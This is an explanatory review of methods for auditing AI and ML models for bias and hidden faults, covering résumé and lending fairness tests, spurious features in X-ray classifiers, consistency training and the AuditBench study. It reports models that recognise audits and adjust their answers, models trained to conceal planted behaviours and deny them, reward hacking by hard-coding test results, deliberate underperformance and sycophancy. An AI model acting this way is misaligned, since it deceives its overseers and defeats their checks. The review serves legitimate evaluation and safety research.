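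The published examples from 2024 suggest a mixture of real errors and unclear questions. One asks how much more ten loaves of bread cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each, and a sensible reader might leave out the donated items. Another gives current prices, mentions that they were 10% lower last year, and asks what a customer should pay now. o1-preview wrongly took off 10%.

The 2024 models gave different answers to versions of the same problem, and many of them probably did slightly worse on the variants on average. It is still unclear why, since larger numbers and memorised questions could both have contributed. The large drop from extra clauses was real, but nobody outside the original team can tell how much of it came from clauses that a careful reader might have used. Newer models seem to cope better, as they did with the irrelevant sentences in Golsefid's tests.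 Testers who add material to a question should have people solve the new version before publishing it.

### Forced choices between equal résumés

Chen and Xiao found that models could infer ethnic background from résumés that all listed the same language. They also tested how the wording of a comparison affects its result. They wrote 20 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney and made 31 versions of each. The versions differed only in a final section on activities and interests, which could indicate an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background explicitly, through community involvement, or only faintly.

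Nine models with downloadable weights identified the intended background 75.7% of the time. They were always right when the clues were explicit, but their success rates ranged from 8.6% to 69.0% when the clues were faintest. A test that used only explicit clues would therefore have missed large differences between models.

The team then had models compare two résumés. When the models had to choose one, they selected the minority versions at 0.39 times the rate of the Anglo versions, far below the US warning level of 0.8. In two-way contests, that ratio would mean the minority version won about 28% of the time. But when the instructions allowed a tie, seven of the nine models declared one in at least 94% of comparisons.

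A forced choice can make a negligible difference decisive. Suppose a model would give one applicant 85.0 points out of 100 and another 85.1. If it must choose, it may pick the second every time, making the selection ratio zero. When Chen and Xiao asked for scores, they estimated that any general difference between minority and Anglo résumés was below 0.13 points out of 100.

Irrelevant features also decided many of the forced choices. The models were strongly biased towards whichever résumé came first. They also tended to choose résumés with the final section over otherwise identical ones without it. They chose the résumé with the section 64.8% of the time when the section contained no ethnic clues, and 58.8% to 63.4% of the time when it did. A tester who compared only a Vietnamese version with a résumé that lacked the section might conclude that the models favour Vietnamese applicants, when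 the models mostly favour longer résumés.

Chen and Xiao call the 0.39 ratio spurious, which may go too far. They presented pairs in both orders, so a preference for the first position alone would give each résumé half the wins. Something in the text must have led the model to pick the Anglo versions more often. The preference was probably real but tiny, and the forced choice exaggerated it.

A tiny preference matters if an employer lets the model decide who gets the last interview, but hardly matters if the employer invites everyone above a certain score. An audit should give the model the same options it would have in the real decision, and report ties as well as wins. An employer can then settle ties at random.

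### A bias that changed direction

Audits of language models have produced conflicting results about which groups the models favour. Lukk (2026) proposed in *FairFund-Bench* that question format is partly responsible. Fourteen models judged 600 appeals for financial help. The models favoured ethnic minorities when they rated appeals one at a time, but penalised some minority groups when they ranked appeals side by side.

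The models divided $10,000 among several people. The racial gap was $36 when the appeals differed only in the names and $121 when the stories differed too. Lukk attributes the smaller gap to models detecting that the obvious comparison is a test and adjusting their answers to treat everyone equally.

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) checked whether the change of direction also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They took 12 existing profiles for each field, paired each with 40 names that signal race and gender, and sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, gave yes-or-no decisions, or ranked four applications with ties allowed.

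### Disguised comparisons and recognised audits

Four copies of one application under four names make an obvious test. Vohra and Ravikiran disguised other comparisons by using four applications of different quality. A single disguised group can't reveal bias, since the applicant with the Black-coded name might just have the weakest application. Across many groups, a balanced schedule solves this problem. A simplified version looks like this:

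| | Strongest application | Second | Third | Weakest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
| Group 2 | Black | White | Asian | Hispanic |
| Group 3 | Hispanic | Asian | White | Black |
| Group 4 | Asian | Hispanic | Black | White |

Each application appears once with each race, so a difference in average rank can't come from the applications' quality. The full schedule also balances the order in which the applications appear.

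The team added two kinds of control. In one, four copies of an application had names of the same race and gender and differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. In the other, a *placebo*, the applications differed in quality but all the names came from the same race and gender. The team then divided these names into made-up groups, so any "bias" between the groups must be a false positive.

In a separate conversation, the team showed each model the request it had received earlier and asked what the request was for. One version of the question offered five possible purposes, including a test of fairness, and the other was open-ended.

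| Four applications that differ in | Ranked as a tie | "Fairness test" chosen from the list | Fairness test in own words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race of the name only | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| A hobby or neighbourhood only | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Quality and race (disguised) | 0% | 70% | 2% |
| Quality only (placebo) | 0% | 74% | 5% |

Models chose "fairness test" for 74% of the placebos, which contained no contrast between races or genders, so the list of purposes evidently suggested the answer. Judging by the models' own descriptions of the requests, the disguise worked almost every time. This evidence is still indirect, because a model's later description of a request doesn't show what influenced its decision at the time.

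The ties don't prove that the models were hiding a preference, even though models can recognise an obvious audit. The models also gave ties when only a hobby differed, and a tie is the right answer for two equally good applications. With identical applications, nobody can separate the effect of recognising the test from the effect of having nothing to choose between. The same uncertainty affects Lukk's comparison of $36 with $121.

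### Thirty-six tests at once

Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36 comparisons: three fields, three question formats, and four groups (Black, Hispanic and Asian names against White ones, and female names against male ones). If none of the differences is real, each test still has a 5% chance of reporting one. The average number of false positives is then

36 × 0.05 = 1.8

If 36 tests are independent and each has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95³⁶, or 84%. A tester who reported only the statistically significant results would therefore usually report a bias, even if the models were perfectly fair.

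Vohra and Ravikiran corrected for multiple testing with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which UNMASK also uses. With 36 tests, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.05/36, or about 0.14%, to pass on its own. The Holm correction is stricter because it limits the chance of accepting any false positives, while Benjamini–Hochberg limits only their expected share of the accepted results.

None of the 36 differences remained significant after correction for multiple tests. In lending, models rated applications with Black-coded names 0.045 points higher than those with White-coded names (95% interval 0.016 to 0.074). This estimate is about three standard errors from zero, and chance alone would produce one that large about 0.3% of the time. That is not enough evidence for the most extreme of 36 results, though it would be good evidence from a single planned test. The estimate in hiring was almost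 the same, at 0.047 points, so the models may well have a slight preference for Black-coded names when they rate applications one at a time. Correcting for multiple tests reduces false positives but also misses some real effects.

The order of the applications mattered about as much as the names. Being listed first improved an applicant's rank by 0.11 positions (0.03 to 0.18), or 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest difference associated with race or gender was 0.049 standard deviations. The position effect is not clearly larger, because the gap between these two figures could easily be chance.

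### Planted controls

A test that finds nothing may be unable to find anything. In Chen and Xiao's résumé experiment, for example, most models shortlisted every applicant, so their yes-or-no answers could not have revealed a preference. A *planted control* checks for this problem. The tester puts in a fault of known size and sees whether the analysis recovers it. Vohra and Ravikiran planted differences of four sizes in the disguised triage rankings:

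| Planted difference | Recovered difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 (−0.12 to 0.17) |
| 0.10 | 0.08 (−0.07 to 0.22) |
| 0.25 | 0.19 (0.14 to 0.25) |
| 0.50 | 0.48 (0.33 to 0.62) |

The analysis found the two larger differences. Its estimates of the two smaller ones were close on average, but their intervals include zero, so a tester who didn't know about these differences would have reported no difference. Lukk's disputed ranking effect, 0.067 positions, is in this lower range.

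These controls check the schedule and the calculation, but not whether the models associate the names with a race. If a model doesn't, it will treat all the names alike, and the audit won't measure how it responds to clearer signals of race, such as dialect or a photograph.

### "No difference found" and "difference ruled out"

The absence of a significant difference is compatible with no effect, and also with a large effect that the test was too imprecise to detect. To rule out an effect, a tester needs an *equivalence test*:

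1. Before collecting the data, choose a margin, the smallest difference that would matter.
2. Calculate the 90% interval for the measured difference. (This corresponds to two tests at the 5% level, one for each direction.)
3. If the whole interval lies between minus the margin and plus the margin, conclude that any real difference is smaller than the margin.

Vohra and Ravikiran took their margins from Lukk's results: 0.090 points for ratings and 0.067 positions for rankings. These are the comparisons of Black-coded and White-coded names in hiring:

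| Format | Difference (95% interval) | Margin | Difference as large as the margin ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | 0.047 points (0.002 to 0.092) | 0.090 | Yes, narrowly |
| Ranking, 150 groups | 0.022 positions (−0.090 to 0.134) | 0.067 | No |
| Ranking, 750 groups | 0.008 positions (−0.044 to 0.060) | 0.067 | Yes |

With 750 groups, the standard error is 0.027, so the 90% interval is 0.008 ± 1.645 × 0.027, or −0.036 to 0.052, which is inside the margin. With 150 groups, the difference was also not statistically significant, but the true difference could have been larger than the one Lukk reported.

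The ratings could still reflect a small real preference, because an equivalence test can rule out a large effect without showing that the effect is zero. The team added the last 600 groups after seeing that the first result was inconclusive. They disclose this, but the ranking result is somewhat less secure than if they had fixed the sample size in advance.

In lending and triage, the rankings were too imprecise to support such a conclusion. A difference had to be at least 0.132 positions in lending and 0.232 in triage to have an 80% chance of being detected, and the disputed effect was only a third to a half that size.

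So Vohra and Ravikiran have not shown that Lukk was wrong. They allowed ties, whereas Lukk asked for an order of priority, and the résumé experiment shows how much that difference can matter. When they gave Lukk's original appeals to their five models, both effects were in the same direction as before, but neither was distinguishable from zero. A tester who wants to report that a model is fair should test it in the format the real system will use and state the smallest bias the test could have excluded.

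### An effect of −0.32 that disappeared

Vohra and Ravikiran also produced a false result when they repeated part of the hiring test with two paraphrases of the instructions to see whether the wording mattered. Ratings for Black-coded names appeared to be 0.32 standard deviations lower than those for White-coded names (0.22 to 0.42), a far larger difference than any in the main experiment.

The false result came from how names were assigned to applications. Suppose a program goes through 12 applications repeatedly in the same order, giving each one the next name from a list that cycles through White-, Black-, Hispanic- and Asian-coded names. Because 12 is a multiple of four, the first application gets a White-coded name on every round and the second always gets a Black-coded one. If the second application is weaker, the model will seem biased against Black applicants.

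Something similar had happened here. With the original instructions, the applications that now carried Black-coded names had an average rating of 2.96, compared with 3.39 for those that now carried White-coded names. That gap of 0.43 points, or about 0.32 standard deviations, accounts for the whole effect. When the team compared the groups on the same applications, the change due to the new wording was −0.01 standard deviations (−0.07 to 0.06). A second run, in which every application had the same number of names from each group, gave a similar result.

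The main experiment avoided this error because it paired every application with every name. The error arose in a side check that used only some of those pairs. Testers should therefore recheck the balance whenever they take a subset of the data, by comparing the average quality of each group's applications before they compare the decisions.

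## Failures that these tests cannot detect

A planted control shows that a test can find a fault the tester has already thought of. Unknown faults are harder to find because the inputs that would expose them may be rare or missing from all the available data.

### Features that always agree

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that some shortcuts would go undetected however much a model was tested on collected data. Their example is a patient's position during a chest X-ray. Suppose that in every hospital whose images a tester can obtain, sick patients are X-rayed in one position and healthy patients in another. A model could then diagnose the disease from the position alone.

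Call the visible sign of disease g and the position s, and write each as 1 or 0. For an X-ray x, one model answers g(x) and another answers s(x). If

g(x) = s(x) for every x in the available data

then the two models give the same answer to every X-ray. They have the same accuracy and the same worst-group accuracy, and no other calculation on these answers can tell them apart. Training more copies with different random seeds wouldn't help, because the copies would agree whichever feature each had learned.

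Testing a model on data from another hospital exposes a spurious correlation only if the correlation doesn't hold there. For example, the networks that DeGrave and colleagues trained in 2021 to detect COVID-19 relied partly on the markers that label the left or right side of an X-ray, and they lost about half their performance at new hospitals. But the patient's position had a consistent relationship with the diagnosis in both of the study's datasets, so testing on the second dataset would not have exposed a model that relied on position.

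The argument is valid, but it relies on the strong assumption that position and disease always match, and two datasets are far from covering every hospital. If position and disease failed to match in one patient in 1,000, a set of 10,000 X-rays would contain about ten exceptions, and the two models would give different answers on all of them. The argument also applies only to the data that testers can collect. A single X-ray of a sick patient in the healthy position would distinguish the models. Oh and Jin mention that testers could get one by editing an image to add the disease without changing the position, or by finding a ward where staff position everyone the same way.

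Edits can work very well, as they did for Shah and colleagues, who had built their images of digits and vehicles and knew where each feature was. A tester with X-rays first has to suspect that the model relies on the patient's position. Changing that position also changes how the bones and organs overlap, and a clumsy edit may leave traces that affect the model's answer.

Automatic search reduces the need to suspect a particular feature in advance, but doesn't remove it. UNMASK can propose only features that a line of code can express. An image generator like the one in Detect can vary features that nobody has named, but if disease and position always appear together in its training images, it may learn to change both at once.

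A repair method called counterfactual knowledge distillation uses a teacher to supply knowledge that the training data lacks. The teacher is either a human expert or a model without the shortcut. A generator edits each image until the model's answer changes, and the teacher decides whether the right answer has changed too. If it hasn't, the method adds the edited image to the training data with its original label. Delzer and Bender report that this has reduced reliance on a spurious feature even when the feature and the label agreed in every training example.

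A shortcut does no harm as long as it always agrees with the right answer, but it can cause harm when that agreement ends, for example because a hospital starts to position all its patients the same way.

### Too few exceptions

Usually the features agree in most examples and disagree in a few. Delzer and Bender, of the Technical University of Berlin, studied how much a few exceptions help when data is scarce. For most of their tasks they used 1,000 images, 800 for training and 200 for validation (choosing between versions of a model). In one task, a watermark was bold on 98% of the smiling faces and faint on 98% of the others, so each of the two groups of exceptions had eight training images and two validation images. They then used much larger test sets to measure how well the models worked.

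| Task | Spurious feature | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy, average of four groups | Test accuracy, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright or dark square | Background brightness | 97.5% | 51.1% | 1.8% |
| Smiling or not | Watermark | 94.0% | 51.3% | 7.3% |
| Blond or not | Gender | 92.0% | 72.7% | 38.2% |
| Cancer in tissue samples | Colour tint from the hospital | 99.0% | 55.3% | 9.2% |

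A developer who knows the groups can check the exceptions separately, but with only two validation images from an exceptional group, the score can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A poor model that gets 30% of the group right has a 9% chance of getting both images right. If a developer tries 20 such models and their errors are unrelated, there is an 85% chance that at least one gets a perfect score. A good model that gets 90% of the group right has a 19% chance of missing at least one image.

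Delzer and Bender ran into this problem when they compared five methods for repairing the models. One method reached an average group accuracy of 79.6% on the squares with the true group labels and 86.8% with almost identical automatic labels. The true labels should not do worse, so the difference probably came from unreliable selection. On a larger set of microscope images of ovarian follicles, the version that did best on the validation data scored 76.6% on the test set. Another version, which differed only in how it calculated the direction of the spurious feature inside the network, would have scored 81.1%.

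Four of the five methods also require knowing which images are exceptions. Delzer and Bender used *Spectral Relevance Analysis* (SpRAy), which groups images with similar heatmaps, to find these exceptions automatically. Ideally, one group contains the faces that the model classified by the mouth, and another contains those it classified by the watermark.

SpRAy gave usable groups for five of the nine dataset versions. It worked well on the squares, but some of the usable results were poor. For example, ten of the faces that weren't smiling had a bold watermark, but SpRAy assigned 30 faces to that group, and only six belonged there. On hair colour, it often grouped the photographs by background colour instead of gender, and in one version of the tissue data it grouped images with a black bar across them. The background colours and black bars could be further shortcuts, but the team had no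 labels to check this.

Clustering algorithms almost never produced usable groups on their own, so Delzer and Bender tried many settings and then drew the group boundaries by hand. They could recognise a good result because they already knew what the spurious feature was, and they doubt that someone without this knowledge could have reproduced their result.

Counterfactual knowledge distillation needs no group labels, and it achieved the highest average group accuracy on six of the nine versions. But Bender helped develop the method, and the teacher in these experiments was a model trained on balanced data, which a developer with this problem wouldn't have. The method also failed on one version of the tissue data, where average group accuracy stayed at 75.4% and accuracy in the worst group fell from 42.1% to 36.2%.

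### Consistent and wrong

A consistency test can't detect an error that a model makes on every version of an input. Suppose a model treats the word "ambiance" in a restaurant review as a sign of praise. It rates "The ambiance couldn't make up for the cold food" as positive, and it does the same for any paraphrase that keeps the word. Its flip rate is zero even though every answer is wrong.

Developers also use consistency as a training goal, because a model can learn from its own answers without human labels. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested seven such methods on models with known faults. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. One of their experiments used the "ambiance" shortcut:

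1. Keep only restaurant reviews that mention ambiance and are positive, or that don't mention it and are negative. Train a language model on 2,019 of them to rate sentiment from 0 to 4.
2. Have this model label more reviews. One method, for example, generates three answers and keeps the one in which the model has the most confidence.
3. Train the model again on its own labels.
4. Test it on 4,279 reviews that break the pattern, and count how often it still follows the pattern.

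Five of the seven methods produce new labels in this way. The other two use pairs of prompts, one with a misleading cue and one without, and train the model to respond to both alike. *Bias-augmented consistency training* (BCT) matches the model's outputs, and *activation consistency training* (ACT) matches its internal activations.

Africa and Mani gave models three other faults. *Reward hacking* means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. *Emergent misalignment* is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after narrow training, in this case on risky financial advice. *Sycophancy* here means agreeing with a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem. The last three columns show the average change in how often the fault appeared, in percentage points.

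| Fault | Runs in which it became rarer | Five labelling methods | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −9.1 | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −1.8 | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| "Ambiance" shortcut | 50% | −0.3 | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +4.2 | +18.8 | +10.0 |

Consistency training had no systematic effect on the "ambiance" shortcut, which became rarer in half of the 173 runs. The results for ACT and BCT, with only 20 runs each, are also compatible with chance. Oh and Jin's argument predicts this lack of effect for the labelling methods if the reviews in step 2 came from the same filtered collection as those in step 1, which seems likely. The word and the sentiment always agree in that collection, so a model that relies on the word produces the same labels as one that understands the review.

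The large drops in reward hacking under ACT and BCT may partly reflect general damage to the models. The models averaged 28% after ACT and 26% after BCT on MMLU, a four-option exam on which guessing scores 25%. How much ability they lost is unclear, because two tables in the paper imply different averages for the labelling methods, 52% and 33%.

Africa and Mani suggest that training for consistency removes erratic faults and strengthens stable ones. Sycophantic answers all followed much the same pattern of approval and praise, while reward hacking took many forms. When two models of different sizes answered the same prompts, their answers differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy.

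They also proved when choosing the highest-scoring of several answers makes a fault more common: it does so if higher-scoring answers are more likely to show the fault. Suppose half of a model's answers get a high score, and 60% of these are sycophantic, compared with 40% of the rest. A random answer is then sycophantic half the time. The best of three answers has a high score 87.5% of the time, so the chance that it is sycophantic is

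0.875 × 0.6 + 0.125 × 0.4 = 57.5%

In the experiments, however, the score was mostly a poor predictor of whether an answer showed the fault. Retraining models on their own most probable answers, with no selection, reduced reward hacking by 7.1 points and left sycophancy almost unchanged (−0.7). Learning from their own answers therefore seems to explain much of the improvement in reward hacking, while selecting or revising answers seems to have increased sycophancy.

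The results also depend on the starting model. Sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B but hardly changed in the instruction-tuned version. In the 70B models, the labelling methods worsened reward hacking by 23 points on average and reduced it in none of the ten runs. These larger models had only one run per setting, so the reversal is less certain.

A developer who trains a model for consistency can expect it to do better on consistency tests, whether or not its answers become more accurate. The tests are then weaker evidence of accuracy, so the developer needs edge cases with known answers.

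### Searching for planted faults

Researchers can plant a fault in a model and measure how often auditors find it without being told what it is. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) did this with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, subtly favouring Russia's interests, or giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. Half of the models learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from documents that described it. All were then trained to deny it.

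The auditor was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them described the behaviour. The team repeated this 16 times for every model and set of tools.

| What the auditor could use | Audits that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus conversations collected by Petri | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus many plain texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
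| Chat, plus many prompts that make the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many answers whose opening words are already fixed | 51.6% |

The techniques in the last three rows used a varied set of prompts written by a helper model. When the auditor had to write its own prompts, these techniques did no better than chat. They also require more control over the model's input than an ordinary chat window gives.

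Five other tools used the model's internals. Two of them altered its internal numbers, for example to make it more honest, and three translated the numbers into words. The effect depended on how the model had learned the behaviour and on how strongly it had learned to deny it:

| Source of the behaviour | Training to deny it | Average change from the five internal tools, compared with chat |
|---|---|---|
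| Documents | Weaker | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | Weaker | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

An auditor with an internal tool succeeded in about 35% of audits on average, the same as with chat alone, because the gains and losses nearly cancelled. An auditor with the best behavioural tool succeeded in 58%.

Internal tools did help in particular cases. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. For one of these models, the auditor discovered the scepticism in 1 of 16 attempts by chatting with it. The auditor succeeded in 8 of 16 with a *sparse autoencoder*, which splits a model's internal numbers into features with short descriptions, because it could use features about regulation to choose its questions. It succeeded in 14 with an *activation oracle*, a model trained to answer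 questions about another model's internal numbers, and in 15 with each of two behavioural tools.

No internal tool helped the auditor with the models that favoured Anthropic's staff. Having these models write the user's next message did help, because the invented users often said they worked at Anthropic. The auditor then compared how the models treated people from different companies.

Internal evidence can also be misleading or go unused. Models steered towards honesty often produced false confessions, and the success rate fell to 22.3% with steering. In models that cheated on programming tasks by hard-coding the expected test results, the sparse autoencoder highlighted features about competitive programming. The auditor still asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

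For the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training to deny, the success rate averaged 22.2% across all tools, and no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A stronger auditor might make better use of the same evidence, but allowing ten guesses per audit makes success easier. Narrow training also tends to leave readable traces inside a model, so faults that arise naturally may be harder to find.

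Sheshadri and colleagues cite two earlier experiments with human auditors, both from 2025, that also gave mixed results. In one, three of four teams found a hidden objective. In the other, auditors who could only observe behaviour failed to identify models that deliberately underperformed. A model can be especially hard to catch from its answers if it recognises that it is being audited.

### What a model's internals add

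Models that give the same answers can work differently inside, so examining their internals could in principle distinguish Oh and Jin's two X-ray models. But a heatmap that highlights a feature doesn't show whether the feature is a sign of the disease. In the COVID-19 networks, the heatmaps highlighted the side markers in the same way as cloudy areas of the lungs. Researchers recognised the markers as irrelevant because they knew how radiologists read an X-ray. They then confirmed that the networks relied on the markers by swapping them between images, which changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size.

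*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether internal tools can predict how editing a prompt changes a model's answer. Its system, CHIVE, looks for odd behaviour in a model's answers to real users. An investigating model then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

CHIVE starts from an answer that the investigating model flags as odd, so it will miss a shortcut whose results look normal. It did find a shortcut in how Gemma 3 27B explained a function that picks a random number. Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 answers when the function's two inputs were called "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were called "a" and "b". The model had relied on the names instead of working through the calculation.

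Karvonen and colleagues then gave Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. Some edits had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 points and others by no more than 15. Opus made its predictions either from the conversation alone or with one of three tools that describe a model's internal numbers, including a sparse autoencoder and an activation oracle. None of the tools improved its predictions for either of the two models tested. The tools also didn't improve predictions by GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

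The descriptions usually mentioned both the feature and the behaviour but rarely connected them. For one tool, only 0.6% of the cases where the edit mattered included an explicit statement that the feature caused the behaviour. This resembles the difference between a correlation existing in the data and the model relying on it. A feature can be present inside a model without affecting its answer.

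The experiment allowed the tools to read the internal numbers but not to change them. Changing them, which is a form of editing, can help when a feature is hard to isolate in the input. Karvonen and Marks used it in their hiring tests to reduce the preference for historically Black colleges, but they needed texts that varied in race to find out what to change. Delzer and Bender note the same requirement for two of their repair methods, which calculate the direction of a spurious feature inside the network. At least one class must contain examples both with and without the feature. If every sick patient is in one position and every healthy patient is in the other, no such class exists, and the calculated direction would mix the position with the disease.
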